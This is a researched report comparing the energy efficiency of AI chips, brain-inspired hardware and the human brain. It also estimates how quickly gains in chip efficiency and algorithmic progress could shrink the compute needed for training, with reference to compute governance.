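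Manufacturing contributed little to the step from the H100 to Blackwell, because TSMC makes both on closely related versions of one process. Blackwell joins two large pieces of silicon into one chip with 2.6 times as many transistors as the H100. It does about 2.5 times as many 16-bit operations per second and uses 1.7 times the power.

Specialised circuits made a bigger difference. An ordinary processor core performs one multiplication and one addition at a time, and each instruction adds overhead because the chip has to decode it and fetch its inputs. In 2017 Nvidia introduced tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole grids of numbers. The first version performed 64 multiplications and additions per clock cycle, which spread the overhead across them. On the V100, the first chip with tensor cores, they did about four times as many 16-bit operations per second as the ordinary cores. Chipmakers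 can make that change only once, although later tensor cores handle larger grids. Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 still has about ten times as many transistors for each 16-bit multiplication as the multiplying circuit itself needs, so there is still some room for improvement.

Lower precision saves energy because shorter numbers take less energy to move and need much simpler circuits. In the standard design, the number of transistors in a multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 4-bit multiplier needs about a sixteenth as many as a 16-bit one. Real chips gain less. Even Rubin does 4-bit arithmetic only about nine times as fast as 16-bit.

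Nvidia's best-known claim about progress mixes these sources. "Huang's law", named after the company's chief executive, holds that AI computing speed rose a thousandfold between 2016 and 2024. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that this figure compares 16-bit arithmetic on the older chip with 4-bit arithmetic on the newer one. It also doubles the newer chip's speed by assuming that half the numbers are zeros and can be skipped. With the same precision and no skipping, the speedup is about 130-fold. The newer chip also uses several times as much power, which leaves the 32-fold gain in operations per joule that Zheng and colleagues found.

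### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

To send a bit along a wire, a chip has to charge or discharge the whole wire, which takes energy proportional to the wire's length and to the square of the voltage. A multiplying circuit is microscopic, so its wires are very short, whereas a wire across a large chip is a few centimetres long. Main memory is farther away still, on separate chips.

Ho and colleagues give some typical figures. A 16-bit operation takes about 150 femtojoules, sending one bit across a chip takes 600, and fetching one bit from main memory takes about 5,000. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore uses about 530 times as much energy as calculating with it. (The 64,000-fold ratio mentioned earlier was for adding 32-bit numbers, which is cheaper than multiplying, and it assumed less efficient memory.)

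At its rated speed, an H100 uses about 700 femtojoules in total per 16-bit operation, so on these figures arithmetic accounts for only about a fifth of its energy. The total is this low only because the chip uses each number it fetches in more than a hundred operations. Designers help keep it low by placing small memories beside the arithmetic circuits and stacking the main memory close to the processor.

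Shrinking transistors does little for this problem. The capacitance of a centimetre of chip wire, which determines how much charge the wire takes, has stayed about the same since at least 2007. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the rate per watt at which top chips can read their main memory grew by only 19% a year, compared with 55% for 16-bit arithmetic. The memory trend has held up better than the arithmetic trend. Rubin reads 1.7 to 2.2 times as much data per joule as the H100, a gain of 15% to 22% a year.

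Memory speed matters most when a model serves few people. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* gives the example of a model with 1.6 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers it consists of) running on 20 H100s. The arithmetic for one step takes about 0.05 milliseconds, but reading the model from memory takes 27 milliseconds, so the chips spend over 99% of their time waiting. A company with many users can serve a large batch of them each time the chips read the model. Someone running a single copy in private can't, and so gets far fewer operations per joule than the chips' specifications suggest.

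### How long the gap would take to close

At a steady rate of improvement, the time to close a gap is:

**years = ln(gap) ÷ ln(1 + annual gain)**

If chip efficiency improves by 40% a year, a 36-fold gap would take ln 36 ÷ ln 1.4 = 3.58 ÷ 0.336, or about 11 years, to close. The H100 is 36 times less efficient than the brain at the middle estimate of the brain's computation, 10^15 operations per second, and 3,600 times less efficient at the high estimate, 10^17. The H100 dates from 2022, so the gaps would close in about 2033 and 2046. At the low estimate, 10^13, the H100 is already more efficient than the brain.

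| Annual gain | Basis | 36-fold gap | 3,600-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | Top Nvidia chips, 16-bit, 2007–2025 | 8 years | 19 years |
| 40% | Epoch AI's trend | 11 years | 24 years |
| 29% | Graphics chips, 32-bit | 14 years | 32 years |
| 19% | Memory reading speed per watt | 20 years | 46 years |
| 12% | H100 to Rubin, 16-bit, lower power rating | 32 years | 72 years |

The recent record suggests that the 40% line is too optimistic for 16-bit arithmetic. If that trend had held, Rubin would be about 9 times less efficient than the brain at the middle estimate, but it is 22 to 29 times less efficient.

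With 4-bit arithmetic, Rubin is only about 3 times less efficient than the brain at the middle estimate, and about 300 times at the high one. This may be the fairer comparison, given how imprecise synapses are. But developers can't keep gaining efficiency this way, because they can halve the precision only twice more before reaching a single bit. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that the shrinking can continue. To stay accurate, Nvidia's 4-bit format already needs an extra 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 numbers, which raises the average to about 4.5 bits per number.

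The gap could close faster than chip ratings imply, because data centres can waste less energy even if the chips stay the same. Nvidia says that a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 Rubin chips, or 2,500 watts per chip with everything included. At rated speed, the whole site would then do 1.6×10^12 16-bit operations per joule, 2.8 times as many as an H100 site by Epoch AI's method. The 2,500 watts is a manufacturer's planning figure, and it leaves so little power for other equipment that the chips must run below 2,300 watts.

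Chips can also spend less time waiting. Nvidia reports that its Rubin systems produced ten times as much output per megawatt as its Blackwell systems in a test running the language model DeepSeek-R1. Rubin does only about twice as many 4-bit operations per joule, so most of the gain must have come from elsewhere, such as faster memory and better software. Savings of this kind are limited too. A chip that reaches 30% of its rated speed can improve by at most a factor of about three, and a data center can't use less power than its chips.

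### The ceiling for ordinary silicon

Nearly all processors use a technology called CMOS, in which transistors switch by moving electric charge, and almost all the energy this takes is lost as heat. To estimate how energy-efficient these chips could become, Ho and colleagues added up the least energy one could use for a 4-bit operation.

- For the transistors, Ho and colleagues multiply the energy of one switch by the number of switches per operation. They start from the Landauer limit, add a margin for reliability, and allow 3×10^-20 to 10^-18 joules per switch. A 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch each time. Allowing for control circuits, they use a range of 30 to 3,000 switches.
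- For the wires, they multiply capacitance per metre, average length, number of wires and the square of the voltage. They allow capacitance to fall to a tenth of today's value and wires to shrink to between 12.5 and 190 nanometres per transistor, from about 240. Voltage could fall from about 0.7 volts to between 0.1 and 0.6.

They also found that the current leaking through transistors when nothing is switching was small enough to ignore. They then repeatedly drew random values from these ranges. The geometric mean of the results was 4.7×10^15 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction.

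Dividing by 16 to account for the simpler circuits of 4-bit arithmetic gives 2.9×10^14 16-bit operations per joule, which is 207 times the efficiency of the H100.

| Brain's operations per second | Brain's operations per joule | 16-bit ceiling | 4-bit ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5×10^11 | 580 times above the brain | 9,400 times above |
| 10^15 | 5×10^13 | 6 times above | 94 times above |
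| 10^17 | 5×10^15 | 17 times below | about level |

At the middle estimate, ordinary silicon could probably match the brain. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a one in seven chance that the 16-bit ceiling is too low for that. At the high estimate, 16-bit arithmetic has only about a 4% chance of ever matching the brain. The 24-year extrapolation for that case is misleading, because chips improving at 40% a year would use up the available 207-fold improvement in 16 years, by about 2038.

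The ceiling is probably too high. When estimating wire length, Ho and colleagues consider mainly the wires inside the arithmetic circuit, so their figure leaves out most of the energy used to fetch data. If reading main memory still took 5,000 femtojoules per bit, fetching one 4-bit number would use as much energy as 94,000 operations at the ceiling. They also cite researchers who argue that practical chips need at least 0.5 volts, and an industry roadmap's forecast that transistor spacing will shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037.

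Cannell estimated that the graphics chips of 2021 were within a factor of 10 to 100 of their practical limit, which implies a lower ceiling. For the A100, that limit would be between 8×10^12 and 8×10^13 16-bit operations per joule. Only the top of that range exceeds the middle estimate of the brain's efficiency, and Rubin is already within about a factor of five of the bottom.

Ho and colleagues call their work a first attempt and aim only to estimate the ceiling to within a factor of ten. Their ceiling applies only to digital chips that keep memory apart from the processor and carry signals as electric charge. They exclude chips that calculate inside the memory, use analog circuits, send signals as light, or recover the energy used in each switching operation.

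## Could brain-inspired hardware close the gap sooner?

Brain-inspired chips already use less energy than ordinary AI chips for some tasks, mostly small ones. The best measured result for a language model comes from IBM's NorthPole chip. It produced about 73 times as much text per joule as an H100 serving one user, but only two to nine times as much as ordinary chips serving many users. Nobody has trained a frontier model on brain-inspired chips.

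"Neuromorphic" is a loose label for chips that borrow features of the brain. The features that matter most for energy are placing memory beside computation, computing only when signals arrive, and calculating with analog quantities. A chip can use any one without the others. Ho and colleagues left some of these designs out of their ceiling for ordinary silicon, so those designs could in principle exceed it.

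### Memory beside computation

An H100 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI work. It stores a model in separate memory chips, and fetching a number from them takes hundreds of times as much energy as calculating with it.

One remedy is to add small calculating circuits to the memory chips. Samsung's version, described by Patel and Singh (2026) in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, can read 4.92 terabytes a second inside the memory, four times what the external connection can carry. The added circuits take up area that could have stored data. They are also too simple to run a whole model well, so designers tend to give them only the work that needs the most memory traffic and leave the rest to a GPU. Patel and Singh report that one such design improved energy efficiency by up to 2.67 times on a model with 175 billion parameters.

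The more radical remedy is to put all the memory on the processor. Designers divide the chip into many small cores, each with its own memory for a share of the model, so most data travels a millimetre or two. But fast on-chip memory takes up a lot of space, because each bit needs about six transistors, compared with one in main memory. NorthPole uses about half of its 22 billion transistors to store 224 megabytes, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes of separate memory, about 360 times as much. A large model therefore has to be spread over many chips.

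Moving memory closer lowers the joules per operation. The model still needs the same number of operations.

### Spiking and event-driven activity

In an ordinary neural network, every unit calculates a number at every step and passes it on, even if the number is zero. In a spiking neural network, each unit keeps a running total of the signals it has received. When the total crosses a threshold, the unit sends a brief pulse to its neighbours and resets. Each neighbour adds the strength of its connection to the sender to its own total, and units that receive no pulse do nothing.

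Event-driven hardware can save energy in two ways. It can perform fewer operations, because it skips the work for silent units. Each operation can also take less energy, because a pulse either arrives or doesn't, so the chip can add instead of multiplying.

The first drawback is low precision. A single pulse carries little information, so a unit needs several time steps to convey a graded value. Patel and Singh note that a spiking network converted from an ordinary one typically needs many steps to match the original's accuracy, which makes it slower. Some newer chips, including Intel's Loihi 2, attach a number to each pulse, but this makes the design less simple.

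Irregular activity also adds overhead, because the chip has to route the pulses and look up their connections one by one. Suppose only a tenth of the units fire, so the chip skips 90% of its operations. If the overhead makes each remaining operation use five times as much energy, the saving falls from tenfold to twofold. GPUs avoid this overhead by processing large, regular grids of numbers, including the zeros.

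Spiking networks are also harder to train. The standard method works out how a slight change in each connection would alter the result, but a unit that either fires or stays silent doesn't respond to slight changes. Researchers get around this by replacing the pulse with a smooth curve during training.

Event-driven chips suit inputs that rarely change. In *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power*, Riaz gives the example of event cameras, whose pixels send data only when the scene changes. A camera pointed at an empty road produces almost no data, so the chip has almost nothing to process.

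### Analog calculation inside memory arrays

The third idea uses the memory itself to do the arithmetic. The array is a grid of wires with an adjustable resistor, often called a memristor, at each crossing. Each resistor's conductance (how easily it lets current through) stores one of the model's numbers. To multiply the inputs by the stored numbers, the chip applies the inputs as voltages to the rows. The current through each resistor equals the voltage times the conductance, and all the currents that flow into the same column add together:

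**current in a column = sum of (row voltage × conductance at the crossing)**

An array with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns can do a million multiplications in one step, and the stored numbers never move.

The currents are noisy, however, and the conductances drift over time. Each extra bit of precision halves the noise the circuit can tolerate, and halving random noise takes about four times as much charge. Going from 4-bit to 8-bit precision by adding charge would therefore take about 256 times as much. This makes analog arrays most attractive for models that work well with imprecise numbers.

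The rest of the chip is usually digital, so converters have to turn numbers into voltages and currents back into numbers. The converters can use more energy than the multiplication. Chips that multiply with light have the same problem, and Patel and Singh find that their converters, modulators and light detectors take up most of the energy and area. There is no practical optical memory, so the model has to stay in electronic memory. Several companies that set out to calculate with light now mainly sell optical connections between chips.

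Analog arrays are also inflexible. Changing a resistor's conductance is slower and takes more energy than reading it, which matters a lot when training a model but little when running a finished one.

### The NorthPole test

Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues (2024) describe IBM's test in *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole*. The team took the design of an IBM coding model with 8 billion parameters and kept 14 of its 36 layers, which left about 3 billion parameters. They put each layer on its own NorthPole card and split the output stage between two more, using 16 cards in an ordinary server.

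Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The system handled 28 requests at once, each with a 1,024-token prompt and a 1,024-token reply. It drew 672 watts (42 per card) and generated 28,356 tokens per second, or 42 tokens per joule. An H100 handling a single request generated 406 tokens per second. At 700 watts, that is 0.58 tokens per joule, 1/73 of the system's figure.

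A GPU is least efficient when it handles one request at a time, because each read of the model from memory serves only that request. The same paper gives results for GPUs handling more requests at once, including the L4, a small 72-watt Nvidia chip designed for inference.

| Chip | Requests at once | Wait per token for each user | Tokens per joule | NorthPole's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorthPole | 28 | 1.0 ms | 42 | – |
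| H100 | 1 | 2.5 ms | 0.58 | 73 times |
| H100 | 16 | 4.8 ms | 4.8 | 9 times |
| A100 | 64 | 20 ms | 8.0 | 5 times |
| L4 | 64 | 46 ms | 19 | 2.2 times |

Serving 16 requests at once instead of one made the H100 eight times more efficient and only doubled each user's wait. The paper gives no figure for a single H100 serving more than 16 requests, which would probably have been even more efficient.

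The GPU power figures are also rough. IBM could not measure a GPU's power at each number of requests, so it used one fixed figure per chip. For the H100, it used the chip's maximum power. Appuswamy and colleagues acknowledge that this may understate the GPUs' efficiency. The error is probably largest with one request, when an H100 spends most of its time waiting for data from memory.

NorthPole also used lower-precision numbers than the GPUs. Both stored the model in 4 bits, but NorthPole also used 4 bits for most of its intermediate results, while the GPUs used 16 because IBM knew of no GPU software that used 4 bits for both. IBM attributes NorthPole's lead mainly to the speed of its on-chip memory and only secondarily to lower precision. The lower precision reduced accuracy slightly, from 0.300 for the original model to 0.292 for the NorthPole version on a coding test.

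Some of the differences worked against NorthPole. IBM made the chip on a 12-nanometre process, several generations older than the H100's, and a modern version would be more efficient. NorthPole was also much faster for each user, while GPUs reached their best efficiency only at slower speeds for every user. A person reading a reply wouldn't notice a delay of 46 milliseconds per token, but it would make an AI agent that writes thousands of tokens before each action much slower. For a buyer who needs the fastest possible response, the 73-fold figure is a reasonable comparison.

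NorthPole did better in the test because its circuits spent less time waiting for data, not because its arithmetic is unusually efficient. By IBM's ratings, a card can do about 4×10^14 four-bit operations per second at 42 watts, or roughly 9.5×10^12 per joule. Nvidia's Blackwell is rated at 8.3×10^12 per joule, and Rubin at 1.5×10^13 or more.

NorthPole is not event-driven either. Each of its 256 cores multiplies a dense grid of numbers on every clock tick, doing 4,096 4-bit operations each time. Patel and Singh describe the design as near-memory "rather than strictly spiking". But Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, treat it as an event-driven chip whose work has no clear equivalent in floating-point operations. They cite the 73-fold result as evidence that rules based on operation counts would miss such systems, and they suggest that NorthPole needed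 about 100 times fewer operations than the H100. However, both chips ran the same model, so NorthPole did essentially the same multiplications at lower precision. The test is evidence about energy per operation, not about how many operations AI needs.

If NorthPole's lead over busy GPUs held for all AI work, it would equal 2 to 6.5 years of progress at 40% a year. The gain would come only once, and GPUs have improved since the test.

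### Scaling NorthPole up

IBM has since built a full rack of 288 cards, described in *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy et al., 2025). A model with 8 billion parameters took 84 cards in six servers. The whole installation drew 10 kilowatts by IBM's measurement and served 28 users. It generated about 9,600 tokens per second, or just under one token per joule.

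That figure includes the servers and their fans, which IBM left out of the first test. If each card used the 50 watts IBM budgeted for it, the cards alone generated about 2.3 tokens per joule. They generated 18 times as many with the 3-billion-parameter model, even though the new model was less than three times as large.

The likely explanation is that many cards were idle. A token has to pass through every layer before the model can start on the next token, so a request can occupy only one stage at a time. The larger model had about 80 stages, but the on-chip memory had room for only 28 requests, so about two thirds of the cards must have been idle at any moment while the system was generating text. This version also used 8-bit numbers for intermediate results, which halves NorthPole's peak speed.

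DeBole and colleagues don't compare the 8-billion-parameter system with GPUs. If a GPU's output falls in proportion to the size of the model, an H100 handling 16 requests at once would generate about 1.8 tokens per joule, and an L4 handling 64 would generate about 7. NorthPole would be only slightly more efficient than the H100 and much less efficient than the L4, though still much faster for each user. This estimate is crude, but it suggests that NorthPole's original lead in energy efficiency doesn't carry over to larger models.

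Frontier models are much larger than this. Patel and Singh cite reports that the largest have a trillion parameters or more. At 4 bits each, a trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes. NorthPole has 192 megabytes of memory in its cores (the other 32 hold data on its way in and out), so the model would need:

**500 gigabytes ÷ 192 megabytes ≈ 2,600 chips**

At 42 watts each, the chips would draw about 110 kilowatts, not counting servers, networking or memory for users' conversations. IBM's plan for a 120-billion-parameter model uses 440 cards. At that ratio, a trillion parameters would take about 3,700 cards. Including servers, as in the 8-billion-parameter test, those cards would draw around 440 kilowatts.

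Seven H100s can hold the same 500 gigabytes and draw about 5 kilowatts. They would generate text much more slowly, but they could run the model. A single private copy of a frontier model would therefore be much harder to hide on NorthPole chips than on GPUs. On-chip memory makes sense only when there are enough users to keep all those chips busy.

Many recent models make this worse because they use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. A GPU system keeps the unused parameters in relatively cheap memory, but on NorthPole even unused parameters take up space on a processor. IBM presents its NorthPole system mainly as a way for businesses to run models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

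### Intel's Loihi and the large Chinese systems

Intel's Loihi 2 is a true event-driven chip. The company's largest system, Hala Point, combines 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, and Intel describes it as a research system. *Emerging tech* (Smolaks, 2025), an assessment for the data-centre advisory firm Uptime Institute, reports that Hala Point simulates 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses on 2.6 kilowatts.

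China's Darwin Monkey is about the same size. Patel and Singh report that it has over 2 billion neurons and 100 billion synapses and runs on about 2 kilowatts. Either machine would need about 2 megawatts if scaled up to 10^14 synapses, the low end of estimates for the human brain. That is 100,000 times the power a brain uses. The comparison isn't exact, because these chips can run faster or slower than real neurons, but it shows that imitating the brain's structure isn't enough to match its efficiency.

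Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report the most informative Loihi result for language in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*. They adapted a 370-million-parameter model in which every connection has one of three strengths (positive, negative or zero), so the chip can add where it would normally multiply. They ran one of the model's repeating blocks on a single chip and estimated the whole model's energy use from preliminary tests.

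By these estimates, Loihi 2 uses about 0.4 joules to generate each token. Two conventional models of similar size used 0.7 to 1.2 joules on a small Nvidia chip for robots and other devices, or roughly two to three times as much. One of the two, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, also scored higher on a set of language tests, averaging 51% compared with about 40% for the Loihi model.

Abreu and colleagues also ran the Loihi model on an H100. When writing one token at a time, the H100 used about 10 joules per token, 25 times as much as Loihi. But when reading a 16,000-token text, which a GPU can process in parallel, the H100 used about a quarter as much energy per token as Loihi. NorthPole's results follow the same pattern. Brain-inspired chips do best when a task has too little parallel work to fully use a GPU.

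This helps explain why the largest efficiency ratios come from tiny tasks. Kashif and colleagues cite a measurement in which Loihi 2 used 0.0025 millijoules to recognise a handwritten digit, while a GPU used 10 to 30 millijoules, or 4,000 to 12,000 times as much. But recognising one digit uses only a minute fraction of a GPU's capacity.

The largest spiking language models are Chinese, and they don't run on neuromorphic chips. *SpikingBrain* (Pan et al., 2025) presents two models, with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. The team converted existing language models to a partly spiking design and trained them further on hundreds of GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX. The further training took less than 2% of the data that comparable models use, but this is because most of the learning had already taken place in the original models.

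A follow-up paper, *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026), puts the earlier 7-billion-parameter model's energy saving at more than 40-fold compared with ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, but calls the saving theoretical. The figure is an estimate of the energy the model's operations could save on suitable hardware, not a measurement of the electricity it uses.

### Small chips and company promises

Two results from July 2026 received wide press coverage. In one, researchers at Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences built a chip that stores data and calculates in the same memory array. *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'* (Chik, 2026) reports that the chip reconstructed the folded surface of a brain in under half a second, which the team says is 50 to 478 times faster than systems using an Nvidia A100. The comparison measures speed rather than energy use,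 covers one specialised medical task, and uses a GPU from 2020. The chip was made with a 40-nanometre process, which is far from the leading edge, so making it did not require the most advanced factories.

The other chip imitates the cerebellum, the part of the brain that coordinates movement, and ignores routine signals. It needed only a ten-thousandth as many calculations, according to Live Science's *New AI chip mimics the human brain's capacity for split-second motor control*. In simulated tests on heart recordings, it detected irregular beats with 98% accuracy. Most heartbeats are normal, so the chip can ignore most of the signal, but a language model writing an essay has no similar quiet periods.

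Companies have made larger promises. SpiNNcloud, a German company that grew out of academic research, says its design produces 78 times as many tokens per watt as GPUs in some applications. Smolaks, who reports the claim, gives no model size or baseline. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years on a new type of chip modelled on the brain (Peddie, 2026, *Intel’s Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs*). Tan cites the brain's 20 watts as a benchmark, but Intel has shown no such chip.

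Rain AI, an American start-up, shows the risk of treating such promises as forecasts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, invested in the company, and OpenAI agreed to buy $51 million of its hardware. Rain never delivered the hardware, and by 2025 it was looking for a buyer after failing to raise the $150 million it needed to continue.

BrainChip, an Australian company, sells low-power neuromorphic processors for cameras and sensors and hopes to run a language model with about 1.2 billion parameters on a small device. Riaz expects neuromorphic chips to work alongside GPUs and take over the jobs where their efficiency matters most. Smolaks thinks wide deployment could come between 2030 and 2040, but found no high-volume application where the technology clearly beat the alternatives.

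### Why training is the harder test

None of these systems has trained a large model. IBM's researchers first trained the small NorthPole model with 16-bit numbers, and used eight H100s for up to two weeks just to adapt the 8-billion-parameter model to lower precision. Pan and colleagues trained SpikingBrain on GPUs. In demonstrations, Darwin Monkey ran models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which also trains on GPUs. Loihi 2 and BrainChip's Akida can learn on the chip, but only at a small scale.

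Precision is one obstacle. Training makes many tiny adjustments to a model, and a 4-bit memory or a noisy resistor can't record them. Developers therefore keep more precise copies of the parameters during training, along with running averages that guide the next adjustment.

These copies take up memory, and chips like NorthPole have little of it. A common training recipe needs about 16 bytes per parameter, 32 times as much as storing the finished model at 4 bits per parameter. For a trillion parameters, that is 16 terabytes, or the on-chip memory of about 83,000 NorthPoles, plus space for the intermediate results that training also stores.

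Training also leaves less energy to save. It processes large amounts of data in parallel, so a GPU can use each number many times after fetching it. At its rated speed, an H100 spends about a fifth of its energy on arithmetic. A new chip that eliminated all the rest would be only about five times as efficient. To do better, it would have to use less energy per operation or need fewer operations. Spiking and analog designs might do one or the other, but nobody has demonstrated this on a large training run.

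Tesla tried to build a training computer around on-chip memory. Its Dojo project linked processors, each with a large amount of fast memory, into a single mesh. Tesla wound the project down in 2025, and Elon Musk called its second generation an "evolutionary dead end". However, Patel and Singh mention reports of a partial revival in early 2026.

Neuromorphic chips are also competing with GPUs that keep improving. A new design has to outperform whatever Nvidia is selling when the design reaches the market, and developers would have to rewrite much of their software to use it. Training a frontier model still takes tens of thousands of conventional AI chips, along with the power and cooling that make them visible.

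## Could AI learn with far fewer operations, as people do?

AI could also save energy by needing fewer operations to learn. By the middle estimate of the brain's computation, a person's brain performs about 1/800 as many operations while growing up as xAI used to train its 2025 model Grok 4. Developers are also reducing the number of operations needed for a given level of performance, but estimates of the yearly reduction range from 1.3-fold to 60-fold, partly because they measure different things. Nobody knows how to build a machine that learns as a brain does. If someone found out, training it might take anywhere from about ten to ten thousand AI chips.

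### Twenty years of learning and one training run

A brain that runs on 20 watts for 20 years uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours. At 10^15 operations per second, it performs about 6×10^23 operations in that time (about 630 million seconds).

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, where one H100-hour is one H100 chip running for an hour. It calculates the energy used by multiplying those hours by the chip's maximum power of 700 watts, then by 2.03 to include other computing equipment and by 1.2 to include cooling and power conversion. It takes three quarters of the result because chips in training draw about three quarters of their peak power on average. This gives 310 gigawatt-hours, and Epoch AI estimates that the run cost $490 million. All these figures are uncertain because the number of chip-hours is based on vague public statements from xAI.

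If the chips ran at 30% of their rated 8-bit speed, 246 million H100-hours comes to about 5×10^26 operations. Grok 4's training therefore used about 88,000 times as much energy as 20 years of a person's brain activity, which splits into two parts:

**88,000 ≈ 800 times the operations × 110 times the joules per operation**

At the middle estimate, the extra operations account for the larger part of the gap, but their share depends heavily on how much computation the brain does.

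| Brain's operations per second | Brain's operations in 20 years | Grok 4's operations | Grok 4's joules per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 6×10^21 | 80,000 times the brain's | about the same |
| 10^15 | 6×10^23 | 800 times | 110 times |
| 10^17 | 6×10^25 | 8 times | 11,000 times |

The energy per operation becomes the larger part if the brain performs more than about 3×10^15 operations per second. If xAI used 16-bit arithmetic at the same 30%, the number of operations would still be the larger part at the middle estimate, at roughly 400 compared with 210 for the energy per operation.

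A 20-year-old and Grok 4 have not learned the same things. Grok 4 has taken in more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes, while the 20-year-old can cook a meal and drive a car. The whole training run took as much energy as the brains of 88,000 people use while growing up, but each person has to learn separately, whereas a model can be easily copied and shared by millions of users. Sharing makes training look much more energy-efficient for society as a whole, but it doesn't help a regulator work out how small a dangerous training run could be.

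### Learning from less data

People are better than AI models at learning from little data, an ability called sample efficiency. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words in 20 years. Training datasets now contain trillions of data points, thousands of times as many, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for governments.

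But a learner can need less data without needing fewer operations. At the middle estimate, the brain performs about 3×10^15 operations for each word a person takes in. A model that used 5×10^26 operations to train on 10 trillion words would perform about 5×10^13 per word, roughly a sixtieth as many. Much of the brain's activity is unrelated to words, so the true difference is smaller. Still, the brain may learn more from each example partly because it performs more operations on it. An AI method that copied this would ease a shortage of training data, but it might not greatly reduce the total operations needed for training.

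### Whether evolution should count

Evolution gave the newborn's brain a head start by shaping its layout, drives and way of learning over hundreds of millions of years. The total activity of every nervous system that lived along the way would far exceed the computation in any AI training run, including Grok 4's.

However, evolution can't have passed on much knowledge. Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, points out that humans have only about 25,000 genes, which have to specify the whole body as well as the brain. That is far too few to record the strengths of 10^14 synapses, so children mostly inherit a way of learning. Byrnes adds that the human brain has changed little since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet people have since learned to do physics and build rockets, which nobody needed on the savannah.

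The nearest equivalent of evolution in AI is research, including the failed experiments that led to today's methods. The Grok 4 figure excludes that research, so a fair comparison should exclude evolution too. Compute controls apply to training runs, and once someone has published a learning method, other developers can use it without repeating the search. Evolution is more relevant to how hard a brain-like method would be to find. It took a very long time to produce the brain, but researchers might need less time because they can study existing brains.

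### How fast the requirement is falling

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the number of operations needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Epoch AI's best-known estimate, from 2024, covers 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that this number halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months), or fell roughly threefold a year.

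Researchers measure gains in AI training efficiency in two ways. One is to find the models that reached a chosen level of performance with the fewest operations at each date, and see how fast that number fell. The other is to fit an equation that relates performance to computing and time. Both methods suffer from a lack of data, because developers often don't disclose how much computing they used. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives an example of how misleading the results can be. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and took roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated, that is a fivefold gain every month, or about 240 million-fold a year.

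More recent estimates tend to be higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, finds that the computation needed to match an existing model's performance fell 16- to 60-fold each year between 2023 and 2025. This estimate includes gains from post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason through problems. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI review and worked on the original threefold estimate, now guesses that the fall is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

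### Scale, data and distillation

A tenfold yearly gain is hard to reconcile with how little model designs have changed. Ho compares OpenAI's GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. At tenfold a year, the newer model's methods should be about a million times more efficient, but the two models have broadly similar designs.

Part of the answer may be that some inventions help large training runs much more than small ones. Around 2018, developers moved from LSTMs, networks that read text one word at a time, to transformers, which process a whole passage in parallel. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this and other changes by training small models with and without them. Epoch AI's data implied a 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, but at small scale Gundlach and colleagues could account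 for less than 100-fold, even after adding improvements they hadn't tested.

Much of the remainder seems to come from the transformer's advantage growing with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that an LSTM needed 7.9 times as many operations as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as many to reach a better one. A 2022 correction to the balance between model size and amount of data also helped large runs most.

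Byrnes explains in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that if developers had adopted the transformer in 2018 and then changed only the size of their training runs, the transformer's lead over the LSTM would have kept growing. Epoch AI's method would have recorded this as continuing algorithmic progress, even though the algorithm had stayed the same.

The experiments behind this explanation were small, though. They used at most 10^18 operations, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the results to 10^23. Ho finds the argument plausible but doesn't think it settles the matter. Models improved a lot in 2025 without much growth in training compute, and Ho thinks better data explains that more easily.

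Developers used to train on more or less raw web pages. They now filter the text heavily, pay experts to write examples, and use AI models to produce more. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Gundlach doubts this in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), at least for general language ability. The programmer Andrej Karpathy needed fewer than 30 billion tokens to train a model that matched the largest version of GPT-2 on a sentence-completion test. The original probably went through about 100 billion. But OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on the same small dataset many times, so some of the reduction came from avoiding repetition. Gundlach attributes a two- to fourfold gain to the quality of the text itself. For specialised tests, such as advanced mathematics, Gundlach finds Millidge's view more convincing.

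Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one, further complicates the count of operations. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of its training compute. This apparent thirtyfold gain in efficiency leaves out the operations used to train the original. Distillation lets developers catch up with an existing model with much less compute, but someone has to train that model first.

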